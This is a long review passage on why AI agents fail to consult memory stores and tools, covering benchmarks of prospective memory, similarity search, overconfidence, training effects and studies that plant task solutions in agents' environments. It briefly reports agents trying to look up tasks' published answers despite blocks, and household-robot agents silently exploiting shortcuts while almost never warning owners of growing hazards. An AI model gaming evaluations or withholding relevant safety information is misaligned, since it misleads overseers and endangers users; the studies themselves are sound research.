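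Hwang and colleagues also tried simply telling the agent, without the tool graph, to try the available tools before giving up and to try another if one failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 0.579 to 0.645, about the same as the 0.643 it scored with the correct tool suggested at every turn. Gemma's score rose from 0.588 to 0.621. Mistral's rise, from 0.545 to 0.594, was not statistically significant.

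The instruction contained no information about which tool to use, so some of the original failures must have come from stopping too early. Random suggestions also raised gpt-oss-20b's score to 0.663. Across conditions, agents made roughly twice as many tool calls on tasks that went from failure to success.

These three models are small, and the strongest models may give up less often. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.724 and 0.701 on the same tasks without added memory, but Hwang and colleagues didn't classify those two models' failures.

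### Whether newer models skip less

Soni's results show little sign of steady improvement. Qwen2.5-32B, released in 2024, skipped 12.1% of needed calls, while two newer models of similar size, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, skipped 21.6% and 19.9%. With 750 tasks, a gap of about eight percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3.6-27B used tool results better than Qwen2.5-32B but still handled fewer of these tasks correctly overall, 79.3% compared with 82.7%.

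Other comparisons are less clear. Grok-4.3 skipped 11.8%, compared with 14.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and Qwen3.5-9B skipped 26.5%, compared with 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the models in each pair differ in more than age.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so they can't show whether the newest models neglect tools less. The planned *Skill Roulette* trials should provide figures for two more recent models.

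## Why agents do not think to look

An agent asked "Where did I leave the charger?" knows what to search for. Tasks rarely include such a cue, so the agent has to notice on its own that something from the past might matter. The picnic request, for example, didn't mention the user's allergy.

The agent must also decide whether to look before it knows what the store holds. Wu and colleagues found that this is hard to judge even from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For most of the open models, small classifiers trained on this activity predicted whether the model needed help more accurately than the model itself did. Classifiers that tried to predict whether a tool would improve the answer brought only small gains. Need depends on the model and the task, but usefulness also depends on what the tool will return. Before it opens the memory store, the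 agent can only guess at *p*, the chance that a lookup will help.

There are two main explanations for why agents don't check their memory or tools. One is that nothing in the task prompts the agent to retrieve the stored information. The other is that the model is confident enough in its existing knowledge that it doesn't seek help.

### Remembering to act

Psychologists distinguish retrospective memory, which means recalling the past, from prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right time or when a particular event occurs. Remembering to take a pill at nine o'clock is an example of prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites a 1984 study suggesting that about half of everyday forgetting is a failure of prospective memory. For an AI agent, prospective memory means acting on earlier information at the right moment without being asked about it.

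*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a four-phase account from psychology: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating the action and carrying it out. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once the slides are approved. The agent has to register the request, remember it during other work, recognise the approval notice as its cue, and send the slides. A discussion of revisions might remind the agent of the request before approval, so finding the right memory isn't enough. A direct question about the slides would test whether the agent had retained the request, but not whether it would recognise the cue.

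### The cello in the taxi

In 1999, the cellist Yo-Yo Ma left his cello in the boot of a taxi. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, use a similar story to test whether models give a reminder that nobody has requested. Each test is a conversation with four parts:

- **Constraint:** the user mentions that the cello was too big for the back seat, so it is in the boot.
- **Unrelated turns:** the conversation moves on to other things.
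- **Trigger:** the user arrives and prepares to leave the taxi.
- **Intervention:** the model should remind the user to take the cello.

The benchmark, published in June 2026, has 1,265 such tasks. They involve misplaced objects and other changes of state, deadlines, personal rules, interrupted work, and temporary shortcuts in code that would be dangerous to release. Zhang and colleagues checked that GPT-4.1 could solve each task when given only the constraint and the trigger. They also discarded tasks for which the model gave the right reminder from the trigger alone.

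Three variations help explain a failure. A matched recall question, such as "Where is the cello?", follows the same conversation and shows whether the model can still find the fact. An overloaded trigger adds a request, such as asking whether to buy flowers for the cello teacher. In a negative control, the reminder is no longer needed, perhaps because the driver has already given it, so the model should not mention the cello.

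The recall questions show that models often fail to act on facts they can still find. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave unprompted reminders over 90% of the time when it saw little besides the constraint and trigger, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. For a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the reminder rate fell from 96% to 44%.

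In the shorter conversations, which averaged about 2,500 tokens, results varied widely between models.

| Correct responses | Clean trigger | Overloaded trigger | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.91% | 22.34% | 82.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.36% | 36.68% | 76.82% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.83% | 64.14% | 62.63% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.75% | 64.55% | 42.90% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98.16% | 91.60% | 43.94% |

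GPT-5.2 at high effort almost never missed a clean trigger, but gave a reminder in 56% of the cases where it shouldn't have. As with tool recall, high scores in the first two columns mean little without the third.

Some of the unnecessary reminders would do little harm, such as reminding the driver about the cello just after the driver has mentioned it. Others are mistakes, such as warning a user about a 50-dollar limit on takeaway orders when the order is for 25 dollars. The instructions may also have encouraged reminders. Except in the coding tasks, the models had instructions to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines, broken rules and unfinished work, and to prefer giving a reminder to letting the user forget. These instructions make the missed reminders more striking.

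Zhang and colleagues also tested adding a sentence to the constraint that asked for a warning if the user seemed to forget it, without saying when that might happen. On tasks about objects and other changes of state, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 57.4% to 100%. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, it rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. GPT-4.1 could therefore recognise the trigger, but it often failed to treat a passing remark as something to act on later.

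Shared words seem to help too. At least 94% of constraints shared no significant words with their triggers in the tasks about objects, deadlines and interrupted work, compared with only 5% in the tasks about personal rules. For example, a user who sets a limit on takeaway orders will probably mention an order when breaking it. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still gave the right reminder about 90% of the time on the personal-rule tasks, while its success on the other three kinds fell sharply. The comparison isn't perfect, because a rule also sounds more like an instruction than a remark about luggage does.

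### Why similarity search misses the note

Many memory systems use similarity search to find notes. The software converts each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the user's latest message in the same way and returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the message's. This works well when the message resembles the note.

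In one *TriggerBench* conversation, the user mentions that he and his partner always make an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 PM. Later, after a long discussion of photography, he says he has been reorganising camera files all afternoon and asks what time it is. The model needs only the turn about the toast, but the search returns six earlier turns about photography because his question resembles them more closely.

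Deadline tasks show how weak the signal can be. The trigger was about as similar to the constraint (0.46 on average, where 1 means identical) as it was to the unrelated turns (0.47). The search returned the constraint in 56.6% of these tasks, not much better than the roughly 38% expected from choosing six earlier turns at random. When the trigger included another request, the rate fell to 15.4% because the search matched the subject of that request instead.

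GPT-4.1 scored 51.62% across all tasks with similarity search and 60.00% with the full conversation. More than a third of this gap came from unnecessary reminders. The search may have returned a constraint without the later turn that resolved it.

In these tests, the software ran the search every time, so the missed notes weren't due to an agent forgetting to look. A simplified version of Letta, a memory system that always keeps a short block of important facts in the prompt, did better. It had the constraint available in 95.1% of deadline tasks, almost always because the constraint was in that block. It scored 62.29% overall, slightly above the score with the full conversation, but gave more unnecessary reminders.

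*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with advice. In one example, a user who is preparing for an important exam wants to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start a popular TV series. Good advice depends on the exam, but the question doesn't mention it. Even with the whole conversation in its context, GPT-4o scored 21.1% on the new questions, compared with 63.0% on the original LoCoMo questions about past conversations. With the best of three similarity searches, it scored 15.6% on the new questions and 45.3% on the original ones.

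Both benchmarks select for difficult cases. Li and colleagues, for instance, removed cases in which the later question resembled the earlier remark. To see how often the problem arises when nobody tunes the wording, Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, had a language model write 48 conversations without checking them against the search system. The search ranked the constraint in the bottom half of the earlier turns in only 17% of the first batch and 29% of the second. Groff concludes that resemblance is usually enough for the search to find the constraint.

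Even in the easy cases, the search put the constraint among its top five results only 55% of the time. It never did so in the hard cases, but their definition more or less guarantees that. Across both groups, it missed the constraint in 55 of 96 tasks. The conversations are synthetic, and the search used a very small embedding model. A better model might miss fewer constraints.

Similarity search can still be much better than no memory system. Bei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on *PM-Bench*, a simulated week of errands and appointments. The model carried out 43% of the due tasks without a memory system, 60% with similarity search, and 70% with their own system, which keeps a list of unfinished intentions and checks each new event against it.

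Other systems also improve results by changing how notes and tasks are matched. *T-Mem* (2026) attaches possible triggers to memories. It scored 5.45 percentage points lower on *Locomo-Plus* than on LoCoMo, while commercial models that read the full conversation scored about 45 points lower. *JustMem* (2026), which can widen a search beyond the words of the question, scored 62.59% on *Locomo-Plus*, compared with 31.67% for the best rival tested. These gains suggest that much of the difficulty is in connecting the task to the note rather than in using the note afterwards.

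### When the cue itself is out of sight

In *TriggerBench*, the constraint and the trigger are both in the conversation. An agent that has not opened its memory store has a harder problem, because it must look there before it can see any cue. *PM-Bench* includes a test of this harder case.

The simulated week has 80 steps. At each step, the agent continues with an ordinary activity, such as making breakfast, and decides whether any postponed task is due. It can also check 11 sources of information, including a clock and an email inbox, but it sees them only when it asks. For example, a user might want an appointment as soon as a slot opens on a website, and the agent will find out about the slot only by checking the website.

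Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight configurations. In the best configuration, the models together completed only 16.7% of the tasks whose cue was in a hidden source other than the clock. A single agent completed at most 15.8%, even when it was automatically prompted every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking. With the same prompts, agents completed 60.4% of the tasks that required checking the clock, where a due time such as nine o'clock indicates which source to check and when.

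More checking didn't solve the problem. A group of agents working together made 1,661 checks across the eight models, compared with 106 for the basic single agent, but completed only 5.0% of the tasks with other hidden cues. They may have checked the wrong sources, checked at the wrong times, or failed to act on what they found. The test covers one simulated week with 15 of these tasks, so the low scores across all configurations are more informative than small differences between them.

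### Trusting what the model already knows

The second explanation is that agents don't look because they already have an answer they trust. *CalVerT* (2026) calls this "parametric over-trust", after the parameters in which a model stores what it learned in training. It also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps searching after it has enough evidence.

Adaptive retrieval, a common approach, searches only when the model seems unsure. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. But *CalVerT* points out that confidence can't distinguish a wrong answer from an equally confident right one. An agent that searches only when unsure will therefore skip the search on its most confident mistakes.

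*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which one model directs others that search the web or write code. When the directing model worked without a reasoning step, it often stopped at a plausible guess from its own knowledge without having another model check it.

Models can also misjudge their abilities when asked directly. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it needed a search tool for each of 817 factual questions. It answered "no" every time and then made no searches. On about 28% of these questions, it had given at least one wrong answer in ten attempts without the tool.

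The model's internal activity was more informative than its answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether the model needed a tool. In the two models they traced, the classifier had judged the need correctly in most of the cases where the model made the wrong decision about calling a tool. When they used the classifier to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions on arithmetic, most of which had been unnecessary calls, fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Llama's errors on the factual questions were more evenly split between unnecessary and missed calls, and the same method reduced them from 28.7% to 15.9%.

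The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model recognises its need but doesn't act on it. That description may be too strong, because the classifier could be responding to features such as the length of a sum, which predict difficulty even if the model hasn't judged its own ability. Still, the results show that a model can skip a call even when it has information about the need for one.

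Agents often accept what a tool tells them, which they wouldn't do if they simply trusted themselves more than outside sources. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with tools that returned plausible but false results. On average, agents adopted the false result 68.0% of the time with web search, and false results often replaced correct answers that the agents had given without tools. So if agents trust themselves too much, this must mainly affect whether they look something up, rather than whether they accept the result. Soni's results fit this, since most models skipped needed calls far more often than they ignored a tool's result.

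Web search also tends to make agents more confident than their accuracy justifies, according to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026). An agent that has searched once might therefore see too little reason to search again or check its notes.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Each explanation accounts for some cases that the other can't. A model can't have learned in training where a particular user put a cello, so misplaced trust in trained knowledge doesn't explain a missed reminder. A missing cue doesn't explain why a model would answer from trained knowledge in Soni's test, because the user asks directly for a company's price-to-earnings ratio and the right tool is in view.

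Saha's coding agent is harder to classify. It may have had no sign that the store held relevant notes, or thought it could manage without them. An experiment that changed one thing at a time could tell which.

| Change or measurement | Expected if the agent lacks a cue | Expected if the agent trusts its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the task to share words with the note's title | More lookups | Little change |
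| Replace a familiar subject with an invented one | Little change | More lookups |
| Measure confidence before the agent decides | Missed lookups at all levels of confidence | Missed lookups mostly when confidence is high |
| State that a relevant note exists, without its contents | Many more lookups | Fewer additional lookups when confidence is high |

The last comparison is the least decisive, because a message about a relevant note also suggests that the agent is missing something, which could lower its confidence. It would be better to measure confidence in a separate copy of the run, because the question itself can change what the agent does next. In the study of the knowing-doing gap, asking models whether they needed a tool changed up to 49% of their later decisions about calling one.

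In that study, many wrong decisions occurred where the classifier's prediction about the need for a tool was strong, and they weren't concentrated where it was uncertain. This counts against the idea that models skip tools only in borderline cases. It doesn't rule out overconfidence, because the classifier's certainty isn't the same as the model's confidence in its answer.

### What more reasoning changes

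Extra reasoning could help with either problem, because it gives a model more chances to connect the present task with an earlier remark and to reconsider its first answer. An improvement at higher reasoning effort therefore doesn't show which problem was the cause.

On *TriggerBench*, reasoning helped GPT-5.2 most with overloaded triggers, where the user also asks for something else. Its success rate on these rose from 64.55% without reasoning to 91.60% at high effort. GPT-5.2 gave unnecessary reminders about as often with reasoning as without it, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with strong reasoning may learn to remind users of everything.

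Reasoning about something else can have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues placed a competition mathematics problem between the constraint and the trigger and kept all of the model's reasoning in the conversation. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took around 3,000 tokens, but only about 40% after problems that took around 50,000. Among the longer attempts, it did somewhat better after solving the problem (47.1%) than after failing (37.8%). They take this as a sign that failed attempts leave less spare capacity, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

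The evidence on overconfidence also mostly favours more reasoning. The directing model that stopped at plausible guesses was more likely to check them when it reasoned first. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that all eight coding models it compared verified more at their highest effort than at their lowest. They also looked for outside help more often, though not always the kind the operator would want. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find a task's published answer online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at its highest setting, even though the test environment blocked these attempts.

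Asking a model to reason before it acts can also suppress tool calls that a task requires. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction reduced unnecessary calls on easy tasks but also necessary ones on hard tasks. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Its output included a plan to call a tool, but it never produced a valid call.

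## How training shapes which resources an agent uses

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to use tools. They usually have it imitate recorded runs, then let it attempt tasks and reward it for good results. Both methods teach the model when to call a tool as well as how. If the training tasks rarely require a lookup, the model can learn to skip lookups and keep skipping them on tasks that need them.

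### Learning from recorded runs

In imitation training, the model sees the record of a run up to a certain step and learns to predict what the agent wrote next, such as a tool call or a final answer. For example, in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, attempt each task five times. They kept only the shortest successful attempt at each task and used these records to train Cohere's Command A Reasoning model.

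Training on only the shortest successful attempt at each task removes mistakes and wasted steps, but it can also remove good habits. Suppose an agent checks its notes, finds nothing relevant and then solves the task. If another attempt solved the task without checking, that attempt is probably shorter, so the training data leaves out the one with the check. If checking helps on one task in ten, the training data could have no examples of it from the other nine.

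The training tasks may also lack important cases. Coding and mathematics tasks usually start in a fresh environment, with no memory store filled by earlier sessions. If every tool provided is useful, the model gets no practice in trying an empty or irrelevant one and moving on. And if the model can solve most tasks from its own knowledge or the files it is given, few runs will fail because it didn't look something up.

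Engländer and colleagues also suspect that a model that imitates a skilled agent's recorded runs may learn to act on information it went looking for, but not on information it comes across by chance, because tool results in those runs nearly always fit the agent's plan. The leading companies publish few details of their training data, so it's unclear how far any of this applies to their newest models.

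### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and software scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely. The score often depends only on the final result.

This can teach an agent to neglect its notes. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and each lookup loses the agent 0.03 points, perhaps because the developer penalises long runs. In training, a lookup raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.82. In deployment, where the notes contain things the agent can't find elsewhere, a lookup would raise it from 0.50 to 0.80.

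| Average reward | Skip the lookup | Make the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 0.80 | 0.82 − 0.03 = 0.79 |
| In deployment | 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77 |

Skipping a resource is the right choice in training, so the agent learns to skip it. If the agent keeps this habit in deployment, it loses 0.27 points per task, and no further training corrects it.

A fairly small change to the training tasks would reverse what the agent learns. Suppose a share *s* of them offered the larger gain of 0.30 and the agent couldn't tell which ones. The average gain from a lookup would be 0.02 + 0.28*s*, which exceeds 0.03 once *s* is above about 3.6%. The agent would then learn to look something up every time, including on the many tasks where a lookup isn't worth it. To learn to do so selectively, it would also need some sign of which tasks offer the larger gain.

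Habits can also become hard to unlearn, because training can't reward a choice that the agent never tries. If an agent makes a lookup in only 2% of its attempts and attempts each task eight times, about 85% of tasks will have no attempt that includes a lookup.

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that answered questions about the positions of objects in photographs and could zoom in on part of an image. During training, the share of attempts in which it zoomed fell from about 20% to about 2%, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. A second agent, which could not zoom in training or testing, reached 58.1%, so skipping the tool was close to the best policy on these questions. Kim and colleagues think the early zooming helped the first agent learn, but the 1.1-point gap could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

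Reinforcement learning can also increase tool use. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), rewarding only correct answers raised the number of turns in which Qwen2.5-7B called a tool from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. This fits the invented example without the penalty for lookups, since 0.82 is better than 0.80. But Kim and colleagues didn't penalize tool calls either, and they excluded attempts that ran over the turn limit instead of counting them as failures. They suspect that direct answers are easier to reinforce because they are shorter, but say they haven't established the cause.

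### How useful calls get blamed for failures

The way training divides credit within a run can also discourage tool use. Many methods give every step the same credit, so a tool call that worked loses credit if the agent later makes an arithmetic mistake. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) works out when tool calls lose more credit than they gain.

Suppose an agent attempts a problem four times. Three attempts succeed, each with two turns and one 40-token tool call. The fourth fails after the agent keeps retrying, using four turns and three such calls. The paper analyses a method that calculates credit as the attempt's reward minus the average reward over all turns, divided by the standard deviation. Six of the ten turns belong to successful attempts, so the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

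| | Tool-call tokens | Credit per token | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successful attempts | 120 | (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.49 = +0.82 | +98 |
| One failed attempt | 120 | (0 − 0.6) ÷ 0.49 = −1.22 | −147 |

The total is −49, although three of the four attempts used the tool and succeeded. In general, the total is negative whenever failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, which often happens because agents tend to retry after an error.

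In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling its tool about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) reports a related failure in small models, which began to confuse the markers that open and close a tool call. In a log that records only valid calls, this failure could look like neglect.

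An agent can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents came to associate a tool with a superficial feature of the prompt, such as a formatting tag, if the two occurred together in training. This happened only with tools the agent already used reliably. The researchers studied unnecessary calls, but the same association might lead an agent to skip a tool when the tag is missing.

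*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) suggests that training may do more to reduce harm from a tool than to teach an agent when it needs one. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the errors that a zoom tool had introduced on questions the model could already answer. The researchers also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both with and without access to the tool. The model never called the tool on 271 of them, though some may have been too hard even with a closer view.

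### Planting the answer where the agent will see it

In an April 2026 study, Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents act on useful information that they weren't looking for. They placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and payments, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

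The discovery rate is the share of runs in which one of the agent's commands brings the planted solution, or a mention of it, into its context. The interaction rate is the share of runs in which the agent then does something with the solution, such as opening the planted file or calling the planted command. Each agent made ten attempts per task.

| Discovery rate / interaction rate | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
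|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.54% / 0.53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A, trained on command-line tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The researchers also report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts includes an interaction. If *c* of *n* attempts do, they estimate it as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

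where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that uses the solution in three of ten attempts has an interaction rate of 30% for a single attempt, but 92% for five. Rates for several attempts can therefore hide how often a single run goes wrong.

The planted solutions substantially improved gpt-oss-120b's results only where it used them fairly often. Its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

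Differences in the instructions probably explain part of the gap between benchmarks. The AppWorld prompt told agents to run the help command before starting, so nearly all of them saw the solution command without having to explore. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found. Even with the instructions to explore and investigate, gpt-oss-120b often did not use the solution file, and without them it used the solution in only 23.1% of runs.

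The file's name made little difference. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b used a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0% of runs, compared with 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh.

### Whether the agents rejected the solution

A planted answer isn't an approved resource, so an agent might leave it alone because it suspects a trap or thinks using it would be cheating. That wouldn't be neglect. To check for this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify every run in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, based on what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting.

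| | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it but made no plan to use it | Suspected a trap | Preferred its own approach | Planned to use it but didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminal-Bench | 50.0% | 44.6% | 0% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AppWorld | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-bench Verified | 96.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | 75.7% | 19.5% | 0% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
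| GLM-4.7, AppWorld | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |

The judge found no run in which the agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. In one AppWorld run, the agent had to message friends and roommates who had no Venmo account. It listed the available apps, including "solution", then went straight to the phone commands.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents don't register the solution as relevant. That fits most of the runs, but gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in almost half of the Terminal-Bench cases. The judge saw only what the agents wrote, which may leave out some of their reasons. In a check of 50 classifications, the quoted evidence was correct each time.

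The agents could use the solution when something drew their attention to it. When prompted to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs and passed 81.7% of the tasks. Asking the agent, when it discovered the solution, whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised the interaction rate from 37.1% to 53.3%. This resembles the missed reminders on *TriggerBench*, where models could still find a fact they had failed to act on.

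### An editing tool, more reasoning and further training

Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files, instead of making them do all their work through the command line, made them less likely to use the planted solution. Engländer and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent.

| | Interaction rate, command line only | Interaction rate, with editing tool | Tasks passed, command line only | Tasks passed, with editing tool |
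|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
| Command A, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

The researchers suggest that an agent with an editing tool falls into a routine of editing code and explores less. The version of Command A in this test was not exposed to the tool during its extra training on coding tasks, so any such routine probably came from earlier training. They also say that removing the tool roughly doubled interaction. It did in SWE-agent, but the effect was smaller in Terminus. The tool also helped agents pass more tasks, so removing it to encourage exploration could easily do more harm than good.

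More reasoning had a larger effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11.1% of runs at low effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. This was mainly because it became more likely to use the solution once it had seen it, with the rate rising from 17.7% to 45.7%. It also found the solution more often at higher effort. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any effort level.

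To study the effect of training breadth, the researchers trained one version of Command A on varied command-line tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. The AppWorld version passed more AppWorld tasks in a single attempt, 44.2% compared with 34.5%. But it used the planted solution at least once in ten attempts on only 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained version. That difference appeared with all three random training seeds.

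On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained version also used the solution less, in 40.8% of runs compared with 50.3%. But it had found the solution less often, and both versions used it about 63% of the time once they had seen it. So narrow training seems to have made the agent explore less on Terminal-Bench, while on AppWorld it made the agent less likely to use what it had seen.

Engländer and colleagues then tried three changes to the imitation data. They selected runs in which the agent's first turns showed curiosity. They removed files partway through a run and put them back later, to simulate a changing environment. They also inserted misleading turns that the agent had to recover from, but didn't train the model to imitate those turns. None of the changes raised interaction rates. The researchers give no figures for these attempts. They also didn't try reinforcement learning, so other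 kinds of training might still work.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the solution-injection test on the newest models. The closest is *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as household robots in a simulated home. Each robot carried out 24 requests, such as finding a set of keys, in a house with patterns that nobody mentioned. In some houses, for instance, an arrow on the floor usually pointed towards the room with the requested item.

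Three of the four agents used such shortcuts. They went to the correct room first 14 to 26 percentage points more often than in matching houses where the shortcut didn't work. But none told the owner about the shortcut. The houses also contained growing hazards, such as a puddle spreading towards a power strip, and the owner received only one warning in 60 episodes. All four agents recognised that the hazard was growing when they saw it develop outside the task.

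Newer models can therefore act on information they weren't looking for, at least when it appears repeatedly and helps with their current task. These results also weaken the evidence from the solution-injection study that agents fail to notice planted solutions. If an agent can use a pattern without mentioning it, it may also have noticed a planted solution that its written reasoning leaves out.

Other work suggests that the problem persists. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) has agents describe how an environment works before and after its rules change. In 36.3% of the relevant episodes, they gave the same description both times. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%, though it may sometimes have failed to look for evidence of the change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) identified 68 runs in which evidence against a mistake appeared before the mistake had visible effects. Agents acted on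 the evidence in seven of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. The researchers studied runs that had gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes in general.

### Whether familiar tools work better

If training creates habits around particular tools, an agent might do better with ordinary file and search tools than with a specialised memory system. Letta, a company that builds memory software, makes this argument in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025). It put the LoCoMo conversations into plain files and gave search tools to an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The agent scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its best version. Letta attributes the result to the extensive practice models get with file operations when they are trained for coding tasks.

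The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Letta's agent could rewrite its query and search again, which might explain its advantage. One of its tools also searched by meaning, so the agent had more than a plain file system. Letta compared its result with a competitor's published score after a dispute over how that competitor had tested Letta's technology. The test also can't show whether agents consult familiar tools more readily, because the harness required the agent to begin with a search.

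*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) has better controls. Its system, REFIND, leaves old conversations unaltered and lets an agent search them by keyword over several rounds. REFIND averaged 58.2% on six sets of memory questions. HippoRAG 2, which organises information into a graph before any questions arrive, scored 53.2%, and a single keyword search scored 48.8%. All the systems used GPT-4o mini.

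To find out what helped, the researchers removed parts of REFIND and tested it with GPT-5 mini on two smaller sets, of 50 and 15 questions.

| Accuracy | 50 questions | 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Several rounds of plain keyword search | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| One search with the chat-specific features | 84.7% | 68.9% |

The chat-specific features include showing the messages around each match, filtering by date and skipping conversations the agent has already seen. Removing them lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on the larger set, although the agent could still use the familiar method of repeated keyword search. The 7.1-point drop on the smaller set amounts to about one question. REFIND's tools also had specialised names, such as "search_chatrecord" and "take_note". REFIND's success therefore seems to come from repeated searching and a design suited to chats,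 rather than from familiar tools.

The clearest evidence for learned tool habits comes from coding. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models either a full set of tools, including tools to read, edit and search files, or little more than a command line.

| Tasks solved | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, command line | Terminal-Bench, full set | Terminal-Bench, command line |
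|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

When given only the command line, the smallest model kept calling tools it knew from training that the harness no longer offered, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended this way. The largest model did somewhat better with the command line alone and cost 30–53% less to run. Mistral's results depended on the task, so no single set of tools was best. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of office work, also found that the advantage of a command line varied between benchmarks.

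Fan and colleagues also gave agents an unfamiliar memory tool, "recall_event", for retrieving old tool results that the harness had removed from the context to save space. In 36 of 64 experimental settings, no agent called it. Ignoring the tool may have been justified, although it looks like the neglect that the familiarity argument predicts. Adding the tool improved results in 15 comparisons, worsened them in 14 and made no difference in three. In the setting where the agent used the tool most, about 4.3 times per task, it solved fewer tasks than without the tool.

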